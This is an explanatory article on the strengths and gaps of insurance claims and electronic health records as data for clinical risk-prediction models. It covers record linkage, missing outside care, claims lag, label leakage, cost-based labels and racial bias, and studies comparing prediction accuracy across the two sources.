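A score of about 30% was enough for the EHR and the linked data to give similar overall rates for 42 common diseases and drugs. Doctors record a chronic disease repeatedly, so a third of the visits can be enough to identify it. The threshold is less reassuring for prediction because the researchers compared rates across groups of patients. Two sources can show similar rates of heart failure even when one lacks a record of a particular patient's admission.

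Because a developer without claims can't calculate the score, the researchers also trained a model to recognise patients above the threshold from EHR data alone. It had an AUC of 0.77, but among patients whose records were complete enough, it wrongly rejected 60% of Hispanic patients and 35% of white patients. A correction brought the two rates closer, to 46% and 50%, partly by rejecting more white patients. Choosing better records for training also doesn't help patients with poor records when the finished model scores them.

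Pooling EHRs from many health systems is another partial remedy. *Validation of a Risk Score for Cancer-Associated Thrombosis Using Nationwide EHR Data* used Cosmos, a database that joins patients' records across participating health systems, but care at other institutions was still missing. The researchers therefore stopped following any patient who went more than six months without a face-to-face visit, even if the patient later returned. This avoids assuming that patients were healthy when their care may have gone unrecorded, but it also cuts short the follow-up of people who stayed away because they were well.

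### Matching people without sharing their names

Linking claims to an EHR fills these gaps more directly, if the two organisations can tell which records belong to the same person. Matching is easiest when both hold the same official number for each patient. The University of Florida team matched patients on Social Security number, date of birth and sex. Kar and colleagues used insurance number, date of birth and sex, and matched 98.7%.

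Companies that trade health data usually can't exchange such details, so they compare hashes. A hash function turns text into a scrambled code, which the industry calls a token. The same text always gives the same token, but recovering the text from the token is very difficult. Each organisation hashes its own patients' details with the same software and then looks for matching tokens.

Yang and colleagues used this method for All of Us, a US government research programme that aims to enrol a million volunteers. They compared its EHR data with claims from Swoop, a company whose data cover over 80% of Americans and whose staff took part in the study. Each participant had two tokens. One combined the last name, first initial, sex and date of birth. The other combined sex and date of birth with Soundex codes for the first and last names, which represent how the names sound. Participants counted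 as matched only if both tokens agreed.

If Swoop's data spelled Mrs Dunn's name "Dunne", the Soundex token would still match, because both spellings have the code D500. But the other token would differ, because changing one letter changes the whole hash, and she would go unmatched. Conversely, twin sisters named Jane and Joan Dunn would have identical tokens, and careless linking could merge their medical histories. The study removed 16,594 participants (3.5%) because they shared both tokens with somebody else.

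Of the 454,116 participants who remained eligible, 95% matched, compared with 41% in the team's previous attempt with the same company. The difference shows how much the match rate depends on the details of the method. But the rate measures how often the tokens agreed, not how often the matches were correct. Checking correctness would require comparing the real identities for at least a sample, which the hashing is meant to prevent.

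A missed match between a patient's claims and health records usually removes that patient from the training data, which matters most if it happens more often in some groups, such as people who change their names. A false match trains the model on a record that combines one person's test results with another person's hospital stays.

### What claims added in All of Us

The main analysis covered 246,128 people, with data from 2011 to 2021. Together the two sources contained about 179 million diagnosis, procedure and drug entries for matched participants with EHR data. Of these entries, 59.4% fell in months when only one source had any activity for that person.

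The claims and EHR data contained nearly equal numbers of diagnoses (36.4 million and 34.6 million). The claims had more than twice as many procedure codes (39.6 million against 17.4 million), while the EHR data had about 50% more drug codes (30.7 million against 20.5 million). Yang and colleagues suggest that over-the-counter medicines explain some of the extra drug codes.

According to the study's abstract, linkage would add about 90 "unique diagnosis codes" per person. That figure applies only to the 178,331 matched participants who had no EHR data in the programme, so everything in their claims counted as a gain. It also counts repeated entries over about a decade, so a patient whose diabetes appeared on 40 bills could contribute 40 of them. The 59.4% finding is more relevant for people who already had EHR data.

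That percentage has weaknesses too. Swoop supplied only monthly counts, so the researchers couldn't see which codes were recorded or whether an entry in one source repeated one in the other. A blood test dated 31 March in the EHR and 1 April in the claims could count as activity in two months, although Swoop said such shifts were rare. Swoop's claims data were also sparse for 2011 and 2012, which would have increased the number of months with only EHR data.

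Claims recorded more care relative to the EHR data for participants who were older, poorer, less educated or Hispanic, even after adjustment for their other characteristics. They also contained relatively more visits and diagnoses for people with schizophrenia, possibly because these patients use more providers. A model trained only on the EHR data could therefore underestimate illness more in these groups than in others.

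### Care that claims miss

Participants without insurance had relatively more data in the EHR, as did those who had joined through the Veterans Affairs health system. Veterans Affairs runs its own hospitals and doesn't bill Medicare for care provided there. A veteran with full Medicare coverage could therefore spend a week in a Veterans Affairs hospital without producing a Medicare claim. The enrolment file would still list her as covered, so a model would treat the absence of claims as evidence that she had been well.

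Claims can miss care even while a patient is enrolled. Enrolment shows that an insurer would have paid for covered care, but some care, such as visits paid for in cash, goes unbilled or is billed to somebody else. In Ontario, Tu and colleagues found two clinics with far more laboratory tests in their own records than in the provincial billing data. They believed that the patients had used hospital laboratories, whose tests were not in the billing data.

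People in private plans have coverage, but researchers may not receive all their claims, which is why the University of Florida team left out Medicare Advantage claims. More than half of eligible people are now in Medicare Advantage, so a model trained only on traditional Medicare has no data from most of the population it might later be used for. Even Swoop's collection depends on which insurers choose to sell their data.

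Changing insurer also cuts off a patient's claims history. Suppose a man has a heart attack in April and joins a new insurer on 1 October. If the new insurer predicts his risk on 1 January from the past 12 months of claims, it has only three months of data, which don't include the heart attack, so his record looks the same as a healthy new member's. The developer could require a full year of enrolment, but then the model would have no prediction for new members. The developer could instead give the model the number of months each person has been covered. The model could then learn that a short, empty history is weaker evidence of good health than a long one, although it still couldn't identify the man who had the heart attack.

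### Who ends up in linked data

Linked data fill many of these gaps, but only for people who appear in both sources, who tend to be sicker. In *Representativeness of Linked Claims-EHR Data*, a conference abstract from May 2026, Parlett, Ketkar and colleagues studied 13,970,339 people in a large US insurance claims research database who had medical and pharmacy coverage throughout 2024. Of these people, 24% also had EHR data for that year.

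| | With EHR data | Without EHR data |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 49 | 37 |
| Women | 58% | 48% |
| In Medicare Advantage | 21% | 5% |
| Living in the Midwest | 43% | 19% |
| Any hospital stay | 9% | 4% |
| Any emergency visit | 21% | 12% |
| Median cost for the year | $3,076 | $1,007 |

Some of this difference is almost unavoidable, because a person has EHR data for 2024 only if she used a participating provider that year, so the group without it includes everyone who saw no doctor. The regional difference probably reflects which health systems share data with the database. Linking didn't guarantee clinical detail either, since only 58% of the people with EHR data had a BMI and 57% had a blood pressure reading.

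These differences can affect a model's calibration. About 5% of people in the whole database had a hospital stay, compared with 9% of the linked group. A model trained on the linked group would predict too many stays if an insurer applied it to everyone, unless its inputs fully explained why the linked group was sicker. Age and diagnoses would explain part of the difference. A developer can check for any remaining error by applying the claims part of the model to members without EHR data and comparing predicted with actual admissions.

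Comparing a linked database with the census can miss this problem, because a database can match the population's demographics and still contain too many sick people. In Parlett and colleagues' data, the linked and unlinked groups were similar in socioeconomic status and in how urban their neighbourhoods were, but their median costs differed threefold. *Oracle Real-World Data*, by Issa, Raad and colleagues at Oracle, describes 26.3 million people whose EHR and claims data the company had linked with tokens. It calls the database's demographic representativeness "optimal" because the 11.1 million people with a recent encounter resembled the US population in age and, broadly, in race. That resemblance does not rule out an excess of sick people.

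### Rules and networks for sharing records

US rules now push insurers and providers to exchange more of these data. A 2024 CMS rule generally requires Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and many insurers that sell individual policies to open several application programming interfaces (APIs), which are standard connections between computer systems, by 1 January 2027. One API gives a member's doctors access to the insurer's claims and clinical data unless the member opts out. Another lets a new insurer request up to five years of history from the previous one if the member agrees, which could restore the missing record of the heart attack in the earlier example. The rule doesn't apply to traditional Medicare, so it would help Mrs Dunn less.

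A third API handles prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. These requests often include test results and other clinical details, so they could give insurers some of the information that claims lack. Insurers would get these details only for patients whose treatment needs approval, which is another form of selection.

Heath (2026), in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, reported on 18 November that most insurers were struggling to connect their computer systems and adapt their ways of working. ONC and CMS have started a 10-to-12-week testing programme, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints*. The programme was announced in mid-November, so a full round would end after the electronic prior authorization deadline. In April, CMS also proposed a further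 rule on data standards and prior authorization for drugs.

Providers can also exchange records through TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement), a federally backed set of rules that connects existing health data networks. The Veterans Affairs and military health systems joined in November 2026, and TEFCA now links more than 110,000 clinical sites, according to *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026). This could give other hospitals access to records of some care that is missing from Medicare claims. But a hospital generally requests records for one patient at a time, often when she arrives for care, so the hospital's data would still have gaps for patients who don't come in.

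Insurers can get members' medical records through TEFCA if the members request them. Pennic (2026), in *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records*, describes how the insurer Oscar Health plans to bring these records into its app from a member's first day of coverage, so that its AI assistant can use them. This could add a lot of information about new members who have no claims yet. But members who choose to share their records may differ from those who don't, so a model trained on the shared records would need the same checks as one trained on other linked data.

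Legal and commercial disputes still limit sharing. Fewer regional exchange organisations now report information blocking, which means interfering with the exchange of health data without a valid reason, but some companies may still do it often (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). There is also concern about sharing too freely. ONC has awarded a new contract to oversee TEFCA's rules as the number of records exchanged rises sharply (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*). Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* lists several disputes, including Epic's lawsuit against a health information network over alleged misuse of medical records. If such cases lead health systems to restrict access, a model that relies on outside records could lose some of its inputs with little warning.

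## Outcomes, cost labels and the timing of the data

Care at another hospital can be missing from a model's label as well as its inputs. A developer who trains a model on one hospital's EHR usually takes the outcomes from that EHR too, so the model learns to predict only the events that this hospital will record.

### Readmissions to other hospitals

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 200 of them are readmitted within 30 days, 50 of them to other hospitals. The first hospital's EHR shows only 150 readmissions, so a model trained on it predicts an average risk of 15% when the true risk is 20%. The model will look well calibrated if the developer tests it on more data from the same EHR, because the test data also lack a quarter of the readmissions.

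A hospital's EHR misses a larger share of readmissions among patients who live far away. Suppose 1,000 patients all have a 20% risk of readmission within 30 days, but 800 live nearby and 200 live an hour's drive away. Of the 160 nearby patients who are readmitted, 20 go to another hospital. Of the 40 distant patients who are readmitted, 30 do. The EHR then shows a readmission rate of 17.5% for nearby patients and 5% for distant ones. A model trained on these records with each patient's address will predict a lower risk for distant patients, and a hospital that uses it to plan follow-up calls will tend to skip them.

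Missed events also distort the AUC, but only slightly if they are unrelated to the model's scores. In the example, 50 of the 850 patients labelled "not readmitted" really were readmitted, and the model can do no better than chance at ranking the recorded readmissions above them. A true AUC of 0.75 would therefore appear as (800 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.5) / 850, or about 0.74. But if the missed events depend on a predictor, that predictor can look useful when it isn't. Distance alone would have an AUC of 0.58 in this hospital's EHR, although it is unrelated to the true risk.

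In *Evaluating risk-prediction models using data from electronic health records*, Wang, Shaw and colleagues (2016) derived formulas for sensitivity and specificity when missed events are unrelated to the predictors. When missed events were related to the predictors, their simulations gave biased estimates of how much a new predictor improved a model, and the bias could go in either direction. They also examined 4,548 heart failure patients discharged from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Of the 1,143 who were readmitted within 30 days, 29% went to a hospital elsewhere in the state. The true readmission rate was about 25%, but counting only readmissions to the health system's own hospitals would give about 18%. In an earlier case study, *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, 47% of readmitted patients went to outside facilities.

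Developers still use these incomplete labels. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, published in November 2026, predicts returns to the same Taiwanese hospital. *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models*, from August, does the same for 57,677 patients of a Chinese hospital. A same-hospital label is reasonable for planning beds, but much less reasonable for deciding which patients need help after discharge.

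### What claims can and can't supply as outcomes

Claims include admissions to any hospital that bills the insurer. Sood, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes*, took their outcomes from claims for this reason. They studied 15,338 adults at Johns Hopkins who had some sign of type 2 diabetes in their data between 2017 and 2019. They compared five definitions of diabetes, mainly to see whether the definition affects how well a model predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. Only 36% of the patients met all five. With inputs and outcomes from the same year, AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.80 for admissions and from 0.73 to 0.74 for emergency visits, depending on the definition.

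The researchers then repeated the analysis with outcomes from the EHR, which left out visits to other health systems. Because patients no longer needed claims data, the sample grew to about 200,000. The overall results were similar, and Sood and colleagues conclude that their findings also apply to health systems that want to predict visits to their own hospitals. The similar results don't show that missing outside admissions is harmless, because the second analysis covered a different group of patients and the paper gives no figures for it. The paper also doesn't report calibration, where the hospital example above had its largest error.

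Claims are also a good source of outcomes such as operations and spending, but deaths are harder to find. Medicare's enrolment data include dates of death, whereas many commercial datasets show only that a member's coverage ended, which could mean that the member died or changed jobs. A hospital claim shows whether a patient died during the stay, but a death at home may not appear in the claims. EHRs miss deaths too, as the University of Florida comparison showed.

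Claims can't show whether a patient is less breathless or has a lower HbA1c. Developers therefore use substitutes, such as an admission for heart failure to represent worsening symptoms, or a new diagnosis code for the start of a disease.

In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested how well a recorded diagnosis works as a label. They used data on 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a study that took blood from every volunteer at enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Among participants with results in the disease range, 19% of those with diabetes, 32% with chronic kidney disease and 62% with anaemia had no earlier diagnosis or treatment on record. Five years later, doctors had recorded diabetes in 81% of these people, chronic kidney disease in 55% and anaemia in 31%.

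Because of this delay, patients have often had a disease for some time before its code first appears. Of the participants whose diabetes first appeared in their records in the year after enrolment, 48% already had blood sugar in the diabetic range at enrolment. A model that flagged these participants at enrolment would have been detecting existing diabetes rather than predicting new cases.

Jeong and colleagues then trained models on identical inputs but different labels, and used each model to select 10% of the undiagnosed people for testing. Models trained on recorded diagnoses identified 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on the blood tests. Judging models by later diagnoses could also favour a model that is worse at detecting existing disease. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who had low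 haemoglobin at enrolment.

These figures overstate how much disease doctors missed, because a single abnormal result is not a diagnosis. A few years later, the study retested some of the people who still had no diagnosis, and only 26% of those who had first tested in the anaemia range were still in it. The data are British and mostly from primary care, so the percentages may not apply to American claims.

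### Cost as a substitute for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes the best-known failure of a label in this field. The paper examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

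The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the health system treated that prediction as a measure of need. The programme automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile. Doctors were asked to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

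The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the patients' EHRs. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Compared with white patients with the same score, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher and worse diabetes control, with HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher.

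Comparing the predictions with actual costs would have revealed almost none of this, because the algorithm was well calibrated for both Black and white patients on cost, the outcome it was built to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

The bias arose because Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, discrimination and mistrust of the health care system reduce the care Black patients receive.

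Better input data alone would not have fixed this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care will cost $10,000 next year and the other's will cost $8,200 because she has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would still rank the second patient as needing less care. Adding laboratory results or clinical notes could make the cost predictions more accurate, but the model would still be trained to predict cost rather than illness.

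To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

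| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of the selected group who were Black, but the group accounted for a smaller share of total costs. Doctors' judgement had corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

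The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data, and the company had not yet put the new label into use when the paper appeared.

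There is a case for predicting cost, since care management programmes are partly meant to save money and costs are easy to measure in claims. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this, but point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and can increase spending on primary care. This makes avoidable cost a better label than total cost, even for an organisation that mostly wants to save money.

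Kusner and Loftus (2020) open *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a comment article in *Nature*, with this case. They argue that developers should first map how factors such as access to care affect the data. They concede that several maps can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments and expert knowledge.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label because it misses illnesses that no doctor has recorded. If Black patients have less access to doctors, their illnesses may be underdiagnosed, and the new label would keep some of the old bias. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of such bias can vary by disease. In their British data, doctors recorded anaemia sooner in non-white participants than in white ones, but after adjustment for other characteristics, they recorded diabetes later. Developers therefore need to check a diagnosis-based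 label against measurements, which usually requires EHR data.

### How long claims take to arrive

Claims lag is the delay between care and the arrival of a complete, settled claim. Providers have up to a year to bill Medicare, but most bill much sooner. Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Original Medicare Claims and Part D Events Maturity* (2026) tracked claims for care in July 2023 and records of drugs dispensed in January 2023. The first four columns of figures show the share of records for which a first version had arrived, and the last column shows the share that had reached their final version.

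| | End of the month of care | One month later | Two months later | Four months later | Final version after four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 44% | 93% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 42% | 91% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Physicians and other suppliers | 46% | 89% | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 2% | 83% | 93% | 97% | 96% |
| Home health care | 26% | 77% | 88% | 96% | 94% |
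| Dispensed drugs | 77% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 87% |

These are the dates when Medicare's contractors processed the claims, and the data take more time to reach whoever runs the model.

Corrections to hospital claims change the payment more often than the principal diagnosis. Of the claims received in the month of care, about 1% later had a different principal diagnosis and 5% had a different payment. The analysis didn't cover secondary diagnoses, which many risk models also use. Drug records arrive quickly but take much longer to become final, because drug plans have until the following June to correct them. The early records are probably good enough for a model that uses only the names of a patient's drugs, but developers should be more cautious about using them to model drug costs.

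Commercial claims can be much slower. According to figures from around 2021 from the data vendor HealthVerity, its closed claims, which come from insurers, were 50% complete after 13 weeks and 90% complete after 21. After eight weeks, a closed dataset had about 1% of its eventual claims, while an open one had about 92%. HealthVerity compared each dataset with a later version of itself, so these percentages don't measure how much of patients' care the data covered.

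Even Medicare's faster timetable is too slow for some predictions, such as Mrs Dunn's risk of readmission within 30 days of her discharge on 24 April. By the end of April, Medicare will have processed fewer than half of that month's hospital claims, and hers is less likely than most to be among them because she left late in the month. A readmission model that relied on claims might have no record of her stay until much of the 30 days had passed. The delay matters less for predicting her costs over the next year.

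### Testing on claims that had not yet arrived

Developers usually train and test models on settled claims, which can make a model look better than it will be in use. Suppose an insurer predicts hospital admissions at the start of each month. 100 of its members left hospital in the previous month and have a 25% risk of another admission, while members without a recent stay have a 2% risk. The settled data include all 100 stays, and the model correctly predicts 25 admissions among these members.

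When the insurer uses the model on the first of the month, it might have claims for only 44 of the stays. The model gives those 44 people a risk of 25% and the other 56 a risk of 2%, so it predicts about 12 admissions instead of 25. The test on settled claims would not have revealed this error, because it included 56 claims that wouldn't have existed yet.

One remedy is to leave a gap between the inputs and the prediction time. If the model uses only care that is at least three months old, nearly all the claims for that care will be available in both training and use. But the model ignores the most recent care, which is often the most informative. The alternative is to train the model on data that is as incomplete as the data it will receive in use, so that it learns that a recent month without claims is weak evidence of good health.

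Outcome data also take time to arrive. An insurer that checks its April predictions in early June will be missing some of May's admissions, so a well-calibrated model will seem to predict too many.

### Discharge codes used to predict the same stay

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction is made. Hospital diagnosis codes are a common source, because coders finalise them after the patient has left. Mrs Dunn's hospital claim lists acute on chronic systolic heart failure, but when she reached the emergency department, the staff knew only that she was gasping and had a history of heart failure.

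Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how large the effect of label leakage can be. They used MIMIC-IV, a public EHR database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019. Their models predicted whether a patient died during a hospital stay from that stay's final diagnosis codes alone. The best model had an AUC of 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used other EHR data.

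The codes that contributed most included cardiac arrest, brain death, palliative care and "do not resuscitate" status. Many of these describe a death that is happening or that doctors already expect. A code for a superficial injury to the cornea was also influential. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that clinicians record such minor problems only when a patient is fairly stable.

The researchers then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during a hospital stay, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from the same stay, against the advice in the database's documentation. The review doesn't show how much this inflated each study's results. A code for long-standing diabetes reveals much less about the outcome than one for brain death, and doctors often know about the diabetes from earlier visits.

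Hospital claims also include a marker for conditions that were present on admission, but coders assign it after the diagnosis codes, so it can't show that anyone knew about the condition when the patient arrived. Codes from earlier stays are safer, provided they were in the data by the prediction time.

Final codes are also a problem when used as labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 tutorial, notes that they don't record when a diagnosis was made. A code for kidney failure might refer to a diagnosis from the first day of a hospital stay or the tenth, so a model trained on that code can't learn how far ahead it is predicting.

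In Sood and colleagues' diabetes study, some models used 2019 data to predict 2019 admissions, so diagnoses made during an admission could count as predictors of it. For one definition of diabetes, the AUC fell from 0.80 with 2019 inputs to 0.70 with 2018 inputs, and that definition went from the best of the five to the worst. Insurers can legitimately use same-year models for purposes such as explaining past costs, but the lower figure is the relevant one for choosing whom to help next year.

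### Orders that reveal what clinicians suspect

EHR data arrive within minutes or hours, so a hospital can make predictions while a patient is still on the ward. But the data also include clinicians' reactions to the patient. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, a model can raise the patient's risk score because of the order. The doctor then learns nothing new from the prediction, even if it is correct.

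Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model for this. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

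| Predictions included | AUC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than guessing. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because less information is available earlier in a stay. The method may also have lowered the model's measured performance, because the researchers used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis often had many more hours in which to reach a high one.

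Epic's second version does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. At a threshold set to catch 60% of cases, most alerts were still false, with a PPV of 13% to 26%. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet.

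The amount of leakage also depends on how a study defines the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics lowered the AUC slightly under one definition and not at all under two others. Even the official time of onset may be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 surveyed clinicians read descriptions of real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis.

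### Replaying the data as they arrived

A developer can check for all these timing errors by replaying the past, giving the model only the data that existed on each date. Ramadan and colleagues recommend a similar approach for EHR data. They advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance and to rely on the time at which the system stored each item, since other timestamps can be misleading. For example, a blood sample taken at 8 am may have no result until noon. The same idea works for claims:

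1. Choose the prediction times, such as every discharge or the first day of each month, and decide which patients the model will score.
2. For each time, rebuild the data as they stood. Include a claim only if it had arrived, and use the version that existed then, even if the provider later corrected it. Do the same for enrolment data, which also change after the fact, as Chronic Conditions Warehouse (2026) explains in a companion paper.
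3. Train the model only on patients whose outcomes were already known by that date, then score the patients chosen in step 1.
4. Wait until the outcomes are complete, and take them from the source that covers the most care. For readmissions, that usually means settled claims.
5. Measure the AUC and calibration, then repeat the test with settled inputs. The difference shows how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that it would not have had.
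6. For a model that uses EHR data during a stay, run the test again with only the predictions made before clinicians placed any order suggesting that they suspected the outcome.

In a replay of Mrs Dunn's discharge on 24 April, the EHR model would have her BNP, oxygen readings and heart ultrasound, but not her final discharge codes. The claims model would probably have her March visit and her furosemide, but nothing about the hospital stay. Both models would be judged on whether she was admitted to any hospital by 24 May.

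Many datasets lack the information needed for a replay. MIMIC-IV has only the final diagnosis codes, and research files of final claims omit earlier versions. A developer can approximate the delays by withholding some recent claims at random, using completeness figures like those for Medicare above. But real delays may not be random. If complicated stays take longer to bill, this method will withhold too few of the sickest patients' claims. An organisation that plans to use a model can avoid this problem by saving a dated copy of its data every month and replaying those copies later.

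## Head-to-head tests of prediction accuracy

Researchers can test how the strengths and gaps of claims and EHRs affect prediction accuracy by building the same model from each source and comparing the results. Few have done so, mostly because a fair comparison requires linked data.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of a claims model and an EHR model tests both on the same people, because AUC depends partly on which patients are being ranked. Suppose an insurer's claims model predicts hospital admissions with an AUC of 0.80, and a hospital's EHR model predicts them with an AUC of 0.75. The insurer's members range from healthy 25-year-olds to frail 90-year-olds, whom almost any model can tell apart. The hospital's patients are mostly old and ill, which makes them harder to rank. This difference in patients could explain the entire gap between the two AUCs.

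Both models also need to predict the same outcome from the same point in time. The outcome has to come from whichever source records it most fully, because an outcome taken from one hospital's EHR would give the EHR model an unfair advantage.

The type of model also matters, and researchers should fit it separately to each source. If they tuned a model on claims and then ran it on EHR data, they would underestimate how well EHR data can predict risk.

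A complete test compares three versions of the model: claims only, EHR only, and both. Many studies run only two. Comparing claims with the combined data shows an insurer what it would gain from buying clinical data, but a hospital needs the EHR-only result to see how well it could predict risk without claims.

Even a test that meets all these conditions covers only people whose claims and health records are linked, who tend to be sicker, so the results may not apply to an insurer's whole membership.

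### Predictions made during a hospital stay

Zeltzer, Balicer and colleagues (2019) ran the largest same-patient test, reported in *Prediction Accuracy With Electronic Medical Records Versus Administrative Claims*. They predicted four outcomes for 118,510 patients with 144,966 stays in eight hospitals, first from claims and then from claims and EHR data together. They tested the models on data not used for training.

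Adding EHR data raised the AUC for death in hospital from 0.897 to 0.950, so when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model ranked about 5% of pairs wrongly instead of 10%. For a stay of seven days or more, the AUC rose from 0.786 to 0.837. The gains were much smaller for readmission within 30 days (0.698 to 0.711) and death within a year (0.902 to 0.912).

EHR data from the first two days of the stay were especially useful for predicting the two short-term outcomes. These data describe the illness that brought the patient in, while past claims describe earlier illnesses. But some of the gain could come from clinicians' orders during those two days, a problem also seen with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The comparison is still realistic for a hospital that wants a prediction on the second day, when it has no claim for the stay yet.

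In a 2020 study of 9,502 patients with heart failure, Desai and colleagues found that adding EHR data to claims improved predictions of death, heart failure admissions and days lost at home, but not of high cost. Claims already contain past costs, which may explain why EHR data didn't improve the cost predictions.

### Why the prediction horizon matters

By the autumn, Mrs Dunn's low oxygen reading from 20 April will matter much less to her risk than her age and her weak heart.

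Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have low oxygen. Within a week, 10% of the low-oxygen patients die, compared with 1% of the others. Everyone who survives the week has the same 15% risk of dying over the rest of the year. Low-oxygen patients are therefore 10 times as likely as the others to die within the week, but only 1.5 times as likely to die within the year (about 24% versus 16%). A model using only the oxygen reading would have an AUC of 0.72 for death within a week and 0.52 for death within a year. The AUC is lower for the year because the early deaths, which the reading predicts equally well in both cases, are a small share of the year's deaths.

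Goldstein, Pencina and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting mortality over different time horizons*, found a similar pattern in older patients on dialysis. They linked EHR data from a national chain of dialysis clinics to administrative data and predicted death over seven periods of different lengths. Vital signs were the most useful predictors in the near term, while demographics and other illnesses became more important over longer periods. The best models used all the data and had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76, higher in the near term. Separate models for each period did better than models of the time until death.

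However, leaving out any one type of data did not meaningfully change the dialysis patients' estimated risks. A type of data can be the best single guide to an outcome and still add little to a model if the other data contain much of the same information. For example, a dialysis patient whose blood pressure is falling may also have a recent diagnosis of heart disease. Dialysis patients are also unusual because they are all seriously ill and clinics see them several times a week. An oxygen or blood pressure reading might add more for patients whom doctors know less well.

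### The same codes from two sources

Researchers at Johns Hopkins took the age, sex, diagnoses and drugs of 85,581 patients from a large provider's outpatient EHR, and the same items from the patients' claims, so that only the source differed. They then ran an established risk model on each source and on both together.

With EHR data alone, the model had an AUC of about 0.81 for hospital admission and about 0.85 for identifying the 1% of patients who used the most care. But the EHR data explained less of the variation in patients' use of care than the claims data did. The AUCs come from a version of the model that uses data from the same period as the outcome, so they don't measure how well the model would predict outcomes in the following year.

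A published objection to this finding, *Incomplete comparisons between the predictive power of data from administrative claims* (2018), points out that the study left out laboratory values, vital signs and free text. Notes in particular can greatly improve disease identification, so the objectors considered it premature to conclude that EHR models may do worse than claims models. The title of the researchers' reply, *A Practical Comparison Between the Predictive Power of Population-based Risk Stratification Models* (2018), describes the study as a baseline for later EHR models.

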